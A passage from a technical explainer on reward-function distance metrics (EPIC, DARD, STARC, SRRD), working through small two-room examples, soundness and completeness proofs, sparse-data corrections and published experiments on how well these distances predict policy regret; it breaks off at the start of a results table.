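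This counterexample depends on sampling impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with states and next states drawn independently, but Wulfe and colleagues' definition lets all three parts of a transition come from a joint distribution, such as transitions recorded in the environment. If coverage includes only possible transitions, the counterexample no longer works. From state 1, for example, the agent must go to state 2 and then to state 3, so every reward in DARD's formula belongs to a possible transition and is zero. Both transformed rewards are then zero wherever DARD compares them. Their correlation is undefined, but any sensible convention would put two all-zero rewards at distance 0.

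DARD is still incomplete. In the renamed rooms, coverage included only possible transitions, yet the distance between two equivalent rewards was 1. In the rooms with unreliable doors, every transition is possible, and DARD gives a distance of 1 between the reward for landing in Left and its negative, although all policies are equally good under both. To avoid this last error, a distance must replace each reward with its expected value over next states, as the STARC metrics do.

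## STARC: distances tied to worst-case regret

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping but not next-state redistribution. Two reward functions can therefore be close under either metric while disagreeing about everything the agent controls, if they share a large term that averages to zero over the environment's transitions. Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics to remove both. They proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can reach every state. But both guarantees involve constants, and a small distance ensures low worst-case regret only if the soundness constant is small too.

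### Building the distance

The first step is a canonicalization c with three properties:

- c is linear.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and next-state redistribution.
- Two rewards have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping and next-state redistribution.

Linearity mostly makes the proofs easier. Joar Skalse, the first author, wrote in a 2025 summary of the work that one could probably drop the requirement with some effort.

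Next, STARC divides each canonicalized reward by its norm, a measure of its size such as the L2 norm, to remove positive scaling. A reward that is zero everywhere after canonicalization stays zero. Finally, STARC measures the distance between the two results using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the L2 distance or the angle between the two rewards.

The easiest canonicalization to compute is value-adjusted levelling:

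c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

Here S' follows the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under R for some fixed policy. Any policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards. Averaging over S' removes next-state redistribution. Shaping disappears as well, because shaping R with a potential Φ changes V by −Φ, and the changes to R and V cancel. The result is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start.

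The pair of two-room rewards that fooled EPIC shows the steps at work. R₁ gives δ for going left and −δ for going right, R₂ does the reverse, and both give the same rewards of 1 or −1 on impossible transitions. With δ = 0.1, EPIC put them 0.10 apart, although an agent trained on R₂ does as badly as possible under R₁. Take V from a policy that picks each action half the time:

| Step | R₁, go left | R₁, go right | R₂, go left | R₂, go right |
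|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| After levelling | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| After dividing by the L2 norm | 0.354 | −0.354 | −0.354 | 0.354 |

The random policy earns zero on average, so V is zero in both rooms and levelling changes nothing. Each levelled reward has magnitude 0.1 on all eight transitions, so its norm is √8 × 0.1 = 0.283. After dividing by the norm, the rewards differ by 0.707 on every transition, and the L2 distance is √(8 × 0.5) = 2, the maximum for two rewards of length 1. The distance is 2 for every δ because δ cancels in the division.

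STARC also removes the effect of shaping. The learned reward at an EPIC distance of 0.32 from the go-left reward gives 0 for staying in Left, −11 for moving to Right, 10 for moving back and −1 for staying in Right. Under the random policy, V is −10 in Left and 0 in Right. The levelled reward for moving to Right is then −11 + 10 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, the same as for the go-left reward. The other three transitions also match, so the STARC distance is 0.

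STARC also corrects the other errors from the two-room examples. When each action sends the agent to either room at random, STARC gives a distance of 2 to the pair of rewards for which both EPIC and DARD gave the wrong distance. When the rooms are renamed, it gives a distance of 0 to the two equivalent rewards that DARD placed at its largest possible distance.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, halve the L2 distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1, like the EPIC distance. The L2 figures below use the same scaling.

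### Policies as points, rewards as directions

A policy's discounted visit count for a transition is the expected number of times the agent makes that transition, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. For an agent that starts in Left, three policies have these counts:

| Policy | Stay in Left | Left to Right | Right to Left | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
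| Always go right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch rooms at every step | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |

The policy's expected return is the sum of each count times the reward for that transition. For the go-left reward, the returns are 10, −10 and −0.53, as before.

The three rows are points in space that form the corners of a triangle. Every other policy, including random ones, lies in that triangle. In general, the policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. Its dimension is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. With 32 states and 4 actions, for example, rewards have 4,096 dimensions, but the polytope has only 96.

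A reward is a vector in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that vector's direction. Any reward splits into a part parallel to the triangle and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect their order. It consists of exactly the shaping and next-state redistribution that canonicalization has to remove. The direction of the parallel part determines the policy ordering, and its length only sets the scale. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance between two rewards is within constant factors of the angle between their parallel parts.

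Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that keeping only the parallel part is a valid canonicalization. This canonicalization gives the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm, since the perpendicular part only increases the norm. Skalse and colleagues call such a canonicalization minimal. They show that exactly one exists for any weighted L2 norm, and that minimal canonicalizations give tighter regret bounds. For the go-left reward, the minimal canonicalization gives about 1.05 for staying in Left, −1.05 for staying in Right, −0.06 for moving to Right, 0.06 for moving back, and 0 for impossible transitions. The norm falls from 2 to 1.49.

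Skalse and colleagues left the minimal versions out of their experiments because they judged that finding them would take too much computation. That seems too pessimistic for the L2 version in a small environment with known dynamics, where finding it is a least-squares problem with one unknown per state. In a large environment, nobody has the full table of transition probabilities this requires, so levelling is the practical choice.

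### Why a small distance limits regret

The proof of soundness starts from the fact that if the two standardized rewards differ by at most x on every transition, any policy's returns under them differ by at most x/(1 − γ). All norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so for any STARC metric there is a constant K such that the returns differ by at most Kd, where d is the STARC distance between the rewards.

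If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then π₁ can beat π₂ under R₁ by at most 2Kd in standardized units, because each policy's return differs by at most Kd between the two standardized rewards. Multiplying this bound by the norm of the canonicalized R₁ converts it to the original units. Canonicalization shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The last step replaces that norm with the range of achievable returns. This range is a norm on canonicalized rewards because it is never negative, scales in proportion to the reward, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is zero only for the zero reward. It therefore differs from the metric's norm by at most constant factors, and the product of these constants is U.

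EPIC fails at this last step. Some rewards give every policy the same return but stay nonzero after EPIC's canonicalization, such as a reward that is 1 or −1 on impossible transitions and 0 elsewhere. The range of returns is zero for these rewards but the norm is positive, so no constant multiple of the range bounds the norm.

In the two rooms, with levelling under the random policy and the L2 norm, this argument gives a U of about 3.4 for an agent that starts in Left. The bound is therefore informative whenever the distance is below about 0.3. The comparable multiplier in EPIC's theorem was 1,280, although that theorem measures regret differently.

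### Why a large distance means regret is possible

The proof of completeness goes in the other direction, starting with a distance and ending with a pair of policies. If two rewards are a distance d apart, the angle between their standardized versions is at least some constant times d. Projecting them onto the space parallel to the polytope may shrink the angle, but only by a limited factor, because the projection never maps two different canonical forms to the same point.

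The polytope has some thickness in each of its dimensions, so a small ball fits inside it. A slice through the ball's centre along the two projected directions is a disc of policies, and R₂ ranks two policies at opposite edges of this disc equally. Because R₁ points in a different direction from R₂, one of these policies is better under R₁, by an amount proportional to the sine of the angle between the directions and to the width of the disc. An agent optimising R₂ may move from the better policy to the worse one, and the R₁ return it would lose is the required lower bound.

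If R₂ ranks all policies equally, it has no direction to compare with R₁'s. The bound still holds, because switching from the best policy under R₁ to the worst does not lower the return under R₂.

A sound and complete distance is unique up to bilipschitz equivalence, meaning that for any two such distances, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. The worst-case regret is at least L₁d₁ because d₁ is complete, and at most U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the bound in the other direction.

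### What "tight" means

Skalse and colleagues call their metrics tight because a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They infer that other metrics are unlikely to improve on them substantially. This is right in that any two tight metrics assign distance zero to the same pairs of rewards, and their distances shrink to zero together. But the claim is too strong for practical measurement, where constant factors matter a great deal.

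The constants can be large even in a tiny environment. In a modified version of the rooms example, an agent in Left has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in Right, whatever it does, and an agent in Right always returns to Left. Both rewards give 1 for choosing "go left" in Right and −1 for choosing "go right" there. In Left, R₁ gives δ for "go left" and −δ for "go right", and R₂ swaps these values. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts in Left and follows the best policy under R₂.

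| δ | STARC distance (levelling, L2) | Range-normalized regret under R₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

The L2 norm weights the two rooms equally, but the agent is almost never in Right, so its return depends mostly on Left. U has to be at least 1,111 here. The regret does eventually fall as δ shrinks, whereas in EPIC's examples it stayed at 1 for every δ. Even so, a measured distance of 0.01 would give little assurance that the regret is low.

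One version of STARC divides each canonicalized reward by its range of returns and defines the distance as the largest difference between the results on any transition. The last step of the soundness proof is then unnecessary, and U has a simple formula, 2/(1 − γ), which equals 20 in the two-room example. But finding the range requires training the best and worst policies for each reward.

Two STARC metrics can also rank the same rewards differently. Suppose the go-left reward is the true one and there are two candidates. The first is the faulty reward from the section on coverage, which gives 3 for staying in Right. The second gives 0 for staying in Left, 0.5 for moving to Right, 1 for moving back and −1 for staying in Right, so an agent trained on it switches rooms at every step.

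| Measure | Reward of 3 for staying in Right | Reward for switching rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Range-normalized regret, starting in Left | 1 | 0.53 |
| Levelling, random policy | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Levelling, policy that goes right 1% of the time | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Minimal L2 version | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three distances are sound and complete, but under one of them the worse reward is slightly closer to the true reward. So the choice of policy for V matters, even though any policy is allowed in theory. The choice of norm also matters. In Skalse and colleagues' tests on random environments, changing only the norms raised the correlation between the distance and regret from 0.71 to 0.87.

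Worst-case regret may also be a poor guide to what a competent optimizer would do. The bounds cover every pair of policies that R₂ ranks in the wrong order or ties, including pairs that no training run would reach. An earlier example changed the go-left reward so that the penalty for going right from Left is 100 instead of 1. Always going left stays optimal, so an agent that finds the optimum has zero regret, but the STARC distance, with levelling under the random policy, is still 0.66.

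This distance is correct, because the changed reward permits some moves between policies that lose much of the return under the original reward. One policy leaves Left 13% of the time and always comes straight back. The changed reward gives it a return of −109, the same as for always going right. Switching from that policy to always going right would lose 88% of the range of returns under the original reward. The distance is a useful warning if an agent might get stuck at a poor policy, but it overstates the danger if training reliably finds the optimum. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is "fairly strong" and that a weaker one might permit more lenient metrics.

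### Needing the dynamics

A STARC distance applies to one environment, but levelling requires only samples from that environment, not knowledge of its dynamics. Skalse and colleagues also suggest computing V in a different environment designed to make the calculation easy. Their proof doesn't mention that each reward should first be replaced with its expected value under the real dynamics. For example, the earlier reward that gives 20 for trying to leave Right and failing is equivalent to the go-left reward if the doors always work, so the distance between them should be 0. Without the replacement, computing V in rooms where the door sticks one time in five makes the 20 affect V, and the distance becomes 0.72.

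The larger loss is that STARC lacks EPIC's guarantee across environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that it can't have a similar one. No matter how little two sets of dynamics differ, rewards that are equivalent under one can be as far apart as possible under the other.

For example, suppose "go left" from Right works 80% of the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward for getting through and subtracting 4,000 for getting stuck leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the distance from the original reward is 0. If the action works 79% of the time, the same changes lower the expected reward of each attempt by 50, so an agent in Right will stay there, and the distance rises to about 0.7.

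The example needs rewards thousands of times larger than the ones that matter, so a reward model with a limited output range could not behave this way. For a fixed pair of ordinary rewards, a small change in the dynamics usually changes the distance only slightly.

### Continuous environments

The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions because they rely on all norms being equivalent up to constant factors, which needn't hold in infinitely many dimensions. The nearly unreachable room shows how the results could fail there, since U grows as the room becomes harder to reach and a continuous environment can contain regions that are arbitrarily hard to reach.

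The upper bound with the constant 2/(1 − γ) still holds for bounded rewards in continuous environments, because the constant doesn't depend on the number of states. But the bound uses the largest difference over all transitions, and finding this from a sample requires an assumption about how quickly the rewards vary.

STARC distances can still be computed in continuous environments. Skalse and colleagues recommend fitting a neural network to V, estimating the expectation over next states from samples, and then estimating the norm and the distance from random transitions. The Pearson distance can replace the last two estimates if the canonicalized rewards average zero over the sampled distribution, and subtracting their mean makes this true. The resulting estimate has no proven guarantee, and its accuracy depends on V. In the simulated arm task Reacher, the estimated L2 distance between two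 equivalent rewards was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Whether the value function gives back the savings

Nyanhongo and colleagues call it "somewhat contradictory" to use value functions in a reward distance, because reward distances were invented to avoid the computation needed to learn a policy. They argue that estimating a value function is iterative and can take about as much computation as some methods for learning a policy, whereas EPIC and DARD need only averages over samples.

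The objection is partly right in large environments, where each reward needs its own value function and fitting a neural network is a kind of training run. But evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one. The agent doesn't have to explore in search of reward, and the data don't change during training because the policy doesn't.

Because the policy is the same for every reward, a developer can also record one set of runs and use it to estimate V for any number of candidate rewards. Training policies would require new runs for each candidate. In a small environment with known dynamics, the developer can compute V without iteration by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per state.

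STARC therefore brings back some of the computation that reward distances are meant to avoid, but much less of the simulation. This extra work is harder to avoid with only a fixed dataset. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distance metrics for offline evaluation when the true rewards are in the dataset, but levelling also requires V for a policy that the data may not cover well.

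### What STARC has helped to prove

The metrics have been more useful in theory, where the difficulty of estimating V doesn't matter. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour by assuming a model of how the agent chooses its actions. Skalse and Abate used STARC to study how wrong the inferred reward can be when that model is slightly wrong. Their earlier work could determine only whether two rewards had the same policy ordering, so it treated a trivial error and a complete reversal alike.

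One common type of agent, the Boltzmann-rational agent, chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. Skalse and Abate prove that when this model of the agent is correct, any two rewards that produce the same policy have a STARC distance of 0. The same holds for agents that maximize causal entropy, which trade reward against the randomness of their behaviour. Optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward, since an agent that always goes left could have either the go-left reward or the version with a penalty of 100, which are 0.66 apart.

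Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's policy varies continuously with its reward, an error in the observed policy, however small, can lead an observer to infer a reward whose distance from the true one is arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent in the two rooms gets 0.001 for going left and −0.001 for going right. At temperature 1, it goes left 50.05% of the time. With the opposite reward, it would go left 49.95% of the time. An observer who mistakes the first frequency for the second is off by only 0.1 percentage points but infers the opposite reward, which is at the maximum distance from the true one.

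This example reflects the choice of metric as much as it reflects inverse reinforcement learning. STARC ignores scale, so it treats an agent that barely prefers left as the complete opposite of one that barely prefers right. That is appropriate if someone will later train an optimizer on the inferred reward, because the optimizer will pursue a tiny preference as hard as a large one. It is less appropriate for describing what the agent cares about, because the agent is nearly indifferent between left and right.

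Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a different problem. If an observer assumes γ = 0.9, the go-left reward and a version shaped with a potential of −1,000 in Right explain the agent's behaviour equally well. But if γ is really 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels, and the shaped reward acts like the go-left reward plus 10 for every arrival in Right. Going right is then the best policy under the shaped reward, and the distance between the two rewards is 1. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them is at least 0.5 from the true reward.

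Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of behavioural models, even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. They prove the same for errors in the dynamics. But getting the temperature of a Boltzmann-rational agent wrong does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

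These are worst-case results, and the discount example again needs shaping far larger than the reward. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose the shaped version. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. They also describe STARC metrics as "quite strong" and suggest that other metrics might allow weaker guarantees. Still, the theorems establish that a good fit to behaviour isn't enough to show that an inferred reward is safe to optimize, even when the behavioural model is almost right.

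## When most transitions are never sampled

The metrics so far assume that the reward of any transition can be looked up, which is true when the reward is a formula or a neural network. But sometimes the only data are a log of transitions and their recorded rewards, as with hospital records or past games. A user can then choose a sensible coverage distribution and still lack most of the rewards needed to compute the averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this transition sparsity and designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) to handle it.

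### Small samples

EPIC's estimate uses a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a batch of N state-action pairs (x, u). For each transition, the canonicalized reward is approximately

R(s, a, s') + (γ/N) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N) Σ R(s, u, x) − c,

where each sum runs over the second batch. A pair supplies an action u and a next state x. The constant c estimates γE[R(S, A, S')]. Gleave and colleagues drop it because it doesn't affect the Pearson distance.

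If R can be evaluated on any transition, a small sample only adds random error. Across 25 comparisons in PointMass, the widest 95% interval was 0.023 for three runs with 4,096 draws per batch, and 0.006 for 30 runs with 32,768 draws per batch.

The random error also depends on how the reward model was trained. In both Bouncing Balls and Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 datasets of each size from a much larger pool and measured how much the EPIC and DARD distances between the true reward and other rewards varied. The two metrics varied about equally when the other reward was the true reward plus random noise. DARD varied much less than EPIC for a model trained on ordinary transitions, but more for a model trained on shuffled transitions.

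Their explanation is that EPIC's result for the ordinary model depends on which out-of-distribution transitions a sample happens to include. For the model trained on shuffled transitions, EPIC's artificial combinations work like extra data.

The study measured consistency, but a consistent estimate can still be wrong. For example, in Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave the good reward model a large distance with a standard error of only 0.002.

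### How missing rewards leave shaping behind

A log is missing most of the transitions that EPIC sums over. Suppose a log from the two rooms contains three transitions, none of which has the agent staying in Right. We compare the go-left reward with its shaped version, where Φ is 0 in Left and 10 in Right. The last two columns omit the constant c.

| Logged transition | Go-left reward | Shaped reward | Go-left after C | Shaped after C |
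|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, go left, Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Left, go right, Right | −1 | 8 | −0.775 | 3.725 |
| Right, go left, Left | 1 | −9 | 0.75 | −4.725 |

Each average should cover four combinations of action and next state, but the log contains only two for transitions from Left and one for transitions from Right. If missing rewards count as zero, the shaped reward averages (1 + 8)/4 = 2.25 from Left and −9/4 = −2.25 from Right. The canonicalized reward for moving from Left to Right is then 8 − 0.9 × 2.25 − 2.25 = 3.725. The EPIC distance between these equivalent rewards is 0.92, only slightly below the 0.95 without canonicalization.

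In general, if the log contains a fraction v of the rewards for transitions out of s and a fraction u of those for transitions out of s', the averages remove only those fractions of the corresponding shaping terms. This leaves (1 − u)γΦ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s), plus some of the average potential of the next states.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Every reward is 1 plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20. They used EPIC to canonicalize the reward of one transition 1,000 times, with new potentials each time. The result never varied when all transitions were sampled, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. Since the unshaped reward is constant, all of this variation comes from shaping that canonicalization failed to remove. DARD and SRRD varied less on the same data.

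An obvious remedy is to divide each sum by the number of rewards found. In the three-transition log, this reduces the EPIC distance to 0.64, which is still far from 0.

### When states and next states differ

Logs also often violate EPIC's requirement that S and S' have the same distribution, because a terminal state appears only as a next state and a starting state may never appear as one. Shaping then leaves behind

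γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')].

Wulfe and colleagues ran Bouncing Balls in 400-step episodes that didn't end at the goal, partly to meet this requirement. But this residual is the same for every transition, so on its own it doesn't affect the Pearson distance.

A shaping residual distorts the distance when it varies between transitions. Averaging only the logged rewards leaves a residual of γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γE[Φ(S₂)] plus a constant, where S₁ denotes the states that follow s' in the log and S₂ those that follow s. In the three-transition log, the agent goes from Left to either room but from Right only to Left, so the average potential of the next state is 5 from Left and 0 from Right. Ignoring the constant, the residual is −0.45 for Left to Left, −4.5 for Left to Right and 4.05 for Right to Left. The last two are more than four times the size of the actual rewards, which are 1 and −1.

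### How SRRD removes the residual

SRRD accepts that different states lead to different next states, and adds four averages to cancel what this leaves behind:

C_SRRD(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ is as before, and S₂ now leaves out terminal states. S₃ contains every state from which the log has a transition, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The SRRD distance is the Pearson distance between two rewards after this transformation.

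For a shaping term, each average removes one potential and introduces another:

| Average | Shaping it removes | Shaping it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| γR(s', A, S₁) | γΦ(s') | γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | −Φ(s) | −γΦ(S₂) |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | none | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |

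The S₅ and S₆ potentials cancel in pairs, so nothing remains if all the rewards are available.

The first five averages use transitions that the agent can make. The last two pair states with the successors of other states, so the log may lack many of those rewards. It should contain some of them, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄. This is also why S₂ leaves out terminal states.

Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that adding averages further ahead would shrink the leftover shaping by a factor of γ each time. In the limit, the averages starting from s' add up to γV(s') and those starting from s to −V(s), where V is the value function of a policy that draws its actions from the distribution of A. SRRD is therefore close to a truncated version of STARC's value-adjusted levelling, although Nyanhongo and colleagues object to how much computation value functions require. Unlike STARC,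 SRRD doesn't average the reward of the transition itself over next states.

The three-transition log shows how much depends on the treatment of missing rewards. The correct distance is 0 throughout.

| Metric | Missing rewards count as zero | Averages use logged rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson distance without canonicalization | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| EPIC | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| DARD | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| SRRD | 0.89 | 0.08 |

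SRRD's main estimate pairs every action with every following state, as its EPIC and DARD counterparts do. Going left never leads to the state Right, so even averages that follow the dynamics are missing at least half their rewards. In a grid with four moves, three quarters of these pairs can't occur away from the walls. Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested averages over only the logged rewards, which generally worked better when data were sparse.

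SRRD's computation grows at the same rate as DARD's. With 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs, it involves about a million rewards. With 32,768 of each, the sample sizes used for EPIC, it would involve about 35 trillion.

### What the proofs establish

The main theorem about sparse data bounds the "relative shaping error", which is the leftover shaping that varies between transitions, divided by an upper bound on the canonicalized reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that the log contains nearly all the rewards used in averages that follow the dynamics.

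This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The proof bounds the leftover shaping by 2M in all three worst cases, so the bounds differ only in their denominators. Each denominator is Z times the number of terms remaining in the metric's formula (two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD), so a metric could lower its bound by adding terms that do nothing. Nyanhongo and colleagues concede that the theorem may not predict the order in practice.

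The steps of the proof contain a better argument. Before it is rounded up to 2M, the upper bound on EPIC's leftover shaping is (1 + γ)M. The corresponding bounds are γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. When γ is 0.7, as in the experiments on sparse data, SRRD's bound is about half of EPIC's, but when γ is 0.99, it is only 2% lower. SRRD may still do better than these bounds suggest, because its leftover shaping consists of averages over many states, which tend to vary less than individual potentials.

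SRRD also has a regret bound, 32K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), which is twice EPIC's. The bound doesn't cover sparse data, because its proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, and one step treats all the sets of following states as identical. With full coverage, SRRD, DARD and EPIC are the same metric, so SRRD is also unsound. In the rooms with unreliable doors, it gives the same small distance to two rewards with opposite policy orderings.

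### Tests with a known answer

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the metrics on a 20 × 20 Gridworld with four moves and a grid version of Bouncing Balls with eight. In each trial, they generated a reward and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always 0. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. They then sampled each reward separately, using between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy, and compared the two on the transitions that both samples contained. They averaged each result over 200 trials.

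In the limited-sampling test, the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, so more runs kept adding new transitions. SRRD approached 0 with the least data, followed by DARD and then EPIC. DARD and EPIC caught up as coverage increased.

In the movement-constraint test, the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, so at most 1,600 of the Gridworld's 640,000 transitions (0.25%) could be sampled, however long the agent ran. SRRD clearly did best, while EPIC did almost as badly as the Pearson distance without canonicalization.

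Even when SRRD does better than the other metrics, its distances can be far from correct. In a further test on a 15 × 15 grid, the SRRD paper compared two shaped samples of one reward learned by AIRL. Even with every possible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, although the correct distance is 0 and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. With 50 or 100 runs of four different policies, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. The paper uses 0.58 as the benchmark and concludes that SRRD is sensitive to the sampling policy, but the more serious problem is that 0.58 is itself so far from 0.

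SRRD lost its advantage in tests with added random noise of up to five times the largest shaped reward, where all the metrics did about as badly as no canonicalization. Filling in missing rewards by regression helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but generally made results worse for sinusoidal or random rewards. In continuous environments, the user must first group states and actions into discrete categories to compute the estimates.

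### Telling agents apart

The second experiment tested whether rewards from the same agent are closer together than rewards from different agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected sets of runs from each agent and obtained a reward for each set. They used three inverse reinforcement learning methods (maximum entropy, AIRL and PTIRL) and, separately, hand-specified rewards. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test reward with the agent that appeared most often among the closest training rewards. They used 70% of the rewards for training and repeated the procedure 200 times.

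Besides the two grids, there were five larger domains:

- Drone Combat is a simulated battle with ten classes of team that differ in sight, health, movement and accuracy.
- StarCraft II is a strategy game with ten classes that differ in tactics and units.
- Robomimic contains robot-arm demonstrations from one human expert, from machines and from a mixed group of people.
- Montezuma's Revenge contains human play of an Atari game at three skill levels.
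- MIMIC-IV contains hospital records, here of 409 patients in five groups by diagnosis.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of reward.

| Domain | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone Combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
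| Robomimic | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. Its lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 combinations and its lead over DARD in 24. The repeats on recorded datasets reuse the same runs, so the tests probably overstate the significance. Most of the gains are modest. In MIMIC-IV, the classifier is right 57% of the time without canonicalization, and SRRD adds only four points. Always guessing the largest group would be right 46% of the time.

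These results are good evidence that SRRD preserves information about which agent produced a reward, but not that it predicts policy performance, because nobody trained a policy on any of these rewards or measured regret. Two agents can perform equally well and still behave differently enough to be easy to tell apart. A small error in a reward can also make a policy trained on it perform badly without changing which agent the reward most resembles.

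Some of the labels also have little to do with an agent's goals. The MIMIC-IV groups are patients' conditions, and the skill levels in Montezuma's Revenge come from the game score, which is also the hand-specified reward. PTIRL contrasts each agent's runs with other agents' runs, so it is designed to produce rewards that differ between agents.

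## How well the distances predict policy performance

A distance can predict performance by ranking a few learned rewards correctly, correlating with regret over many pairs of rewards, or bounding worst-case regret. Most published tests check only the ranking. In PointMaze, for instance, EPIC separated two good learned rewards from two bad ones, and in Reacher, DARD correctly ranked one pair of rewards that EPIC did not.

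EPIC can correlate with regret even though it is unsound, provided that few pairs of rewards have a small EPIC distance but high regret. A STARC metric always gives a valid bound on regret, but it can still rank two rewards wrongly if the constant in the bound is large.

When a test trains policies, a policy can do badly because the learned reward is wrong or because the optimizer failed to maximize it. To tell these apart, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether a learned reward rates the policy trained on it above a policy trained on the true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, policies trained on two learned rewards scored 1,627 and 1,237 by the true reward, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward.

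The policy trained on the first learned reward, which came from a small dataset, scored 1,608 under that reward, while the better policy scored only 1,101, so the reward was wrong. Under the second learned reward, which came from a large dataset, the policy trained on it scored 191 and the better policy scored 816, so the optimizer had missed a policy with a higher learned reward. No reward distance could predict this second failure, so it shouldn't count against a distance.

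### 222 distances in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran the largest test of how well the distances correlate with regret. They tested 222 distances (their count of 223 includes regret itself). Each combines a canonicalization, a norm to divide by (or no division), and a norm for measuring the difference between the resulting rewards.

The environments had 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. From any given state, each action had a non-negligible chance of leading to only about five states. Skalse and colleagues drew a separate random reward for each of the 4,096 transitions, then sometimes made the rewards sparse, rescaled them, or added a constant or shaping.

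Two rewards drawn this way are almost always nearly uncorrelated, so comparing only such pairs would give little information about small distances. Skalse and colleagues therefore moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the result of each step. With 192 environments and 16 pairs of rewards in each, this gave 49,152 comparisons.

For each comparison, they found an optimal policy for each reward, measured its range-normalized regret under the other reward, and averaged the two results. This average is a narrower measure than the regret in STARC's guarantee, but it is probably closer to what a developer with a good optimizer wants to know.

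The table shows some of the correlations with regret. The weighted norms count each transition in proportion to its probability under the dynamics. The last column gives the lowest correlation for any choice of norms, leaving out distances that skip the division. (None of those had a correlation above 0.333.)

| Canonicalization | L2 norms | Weighted L2 norms | L1 norms | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
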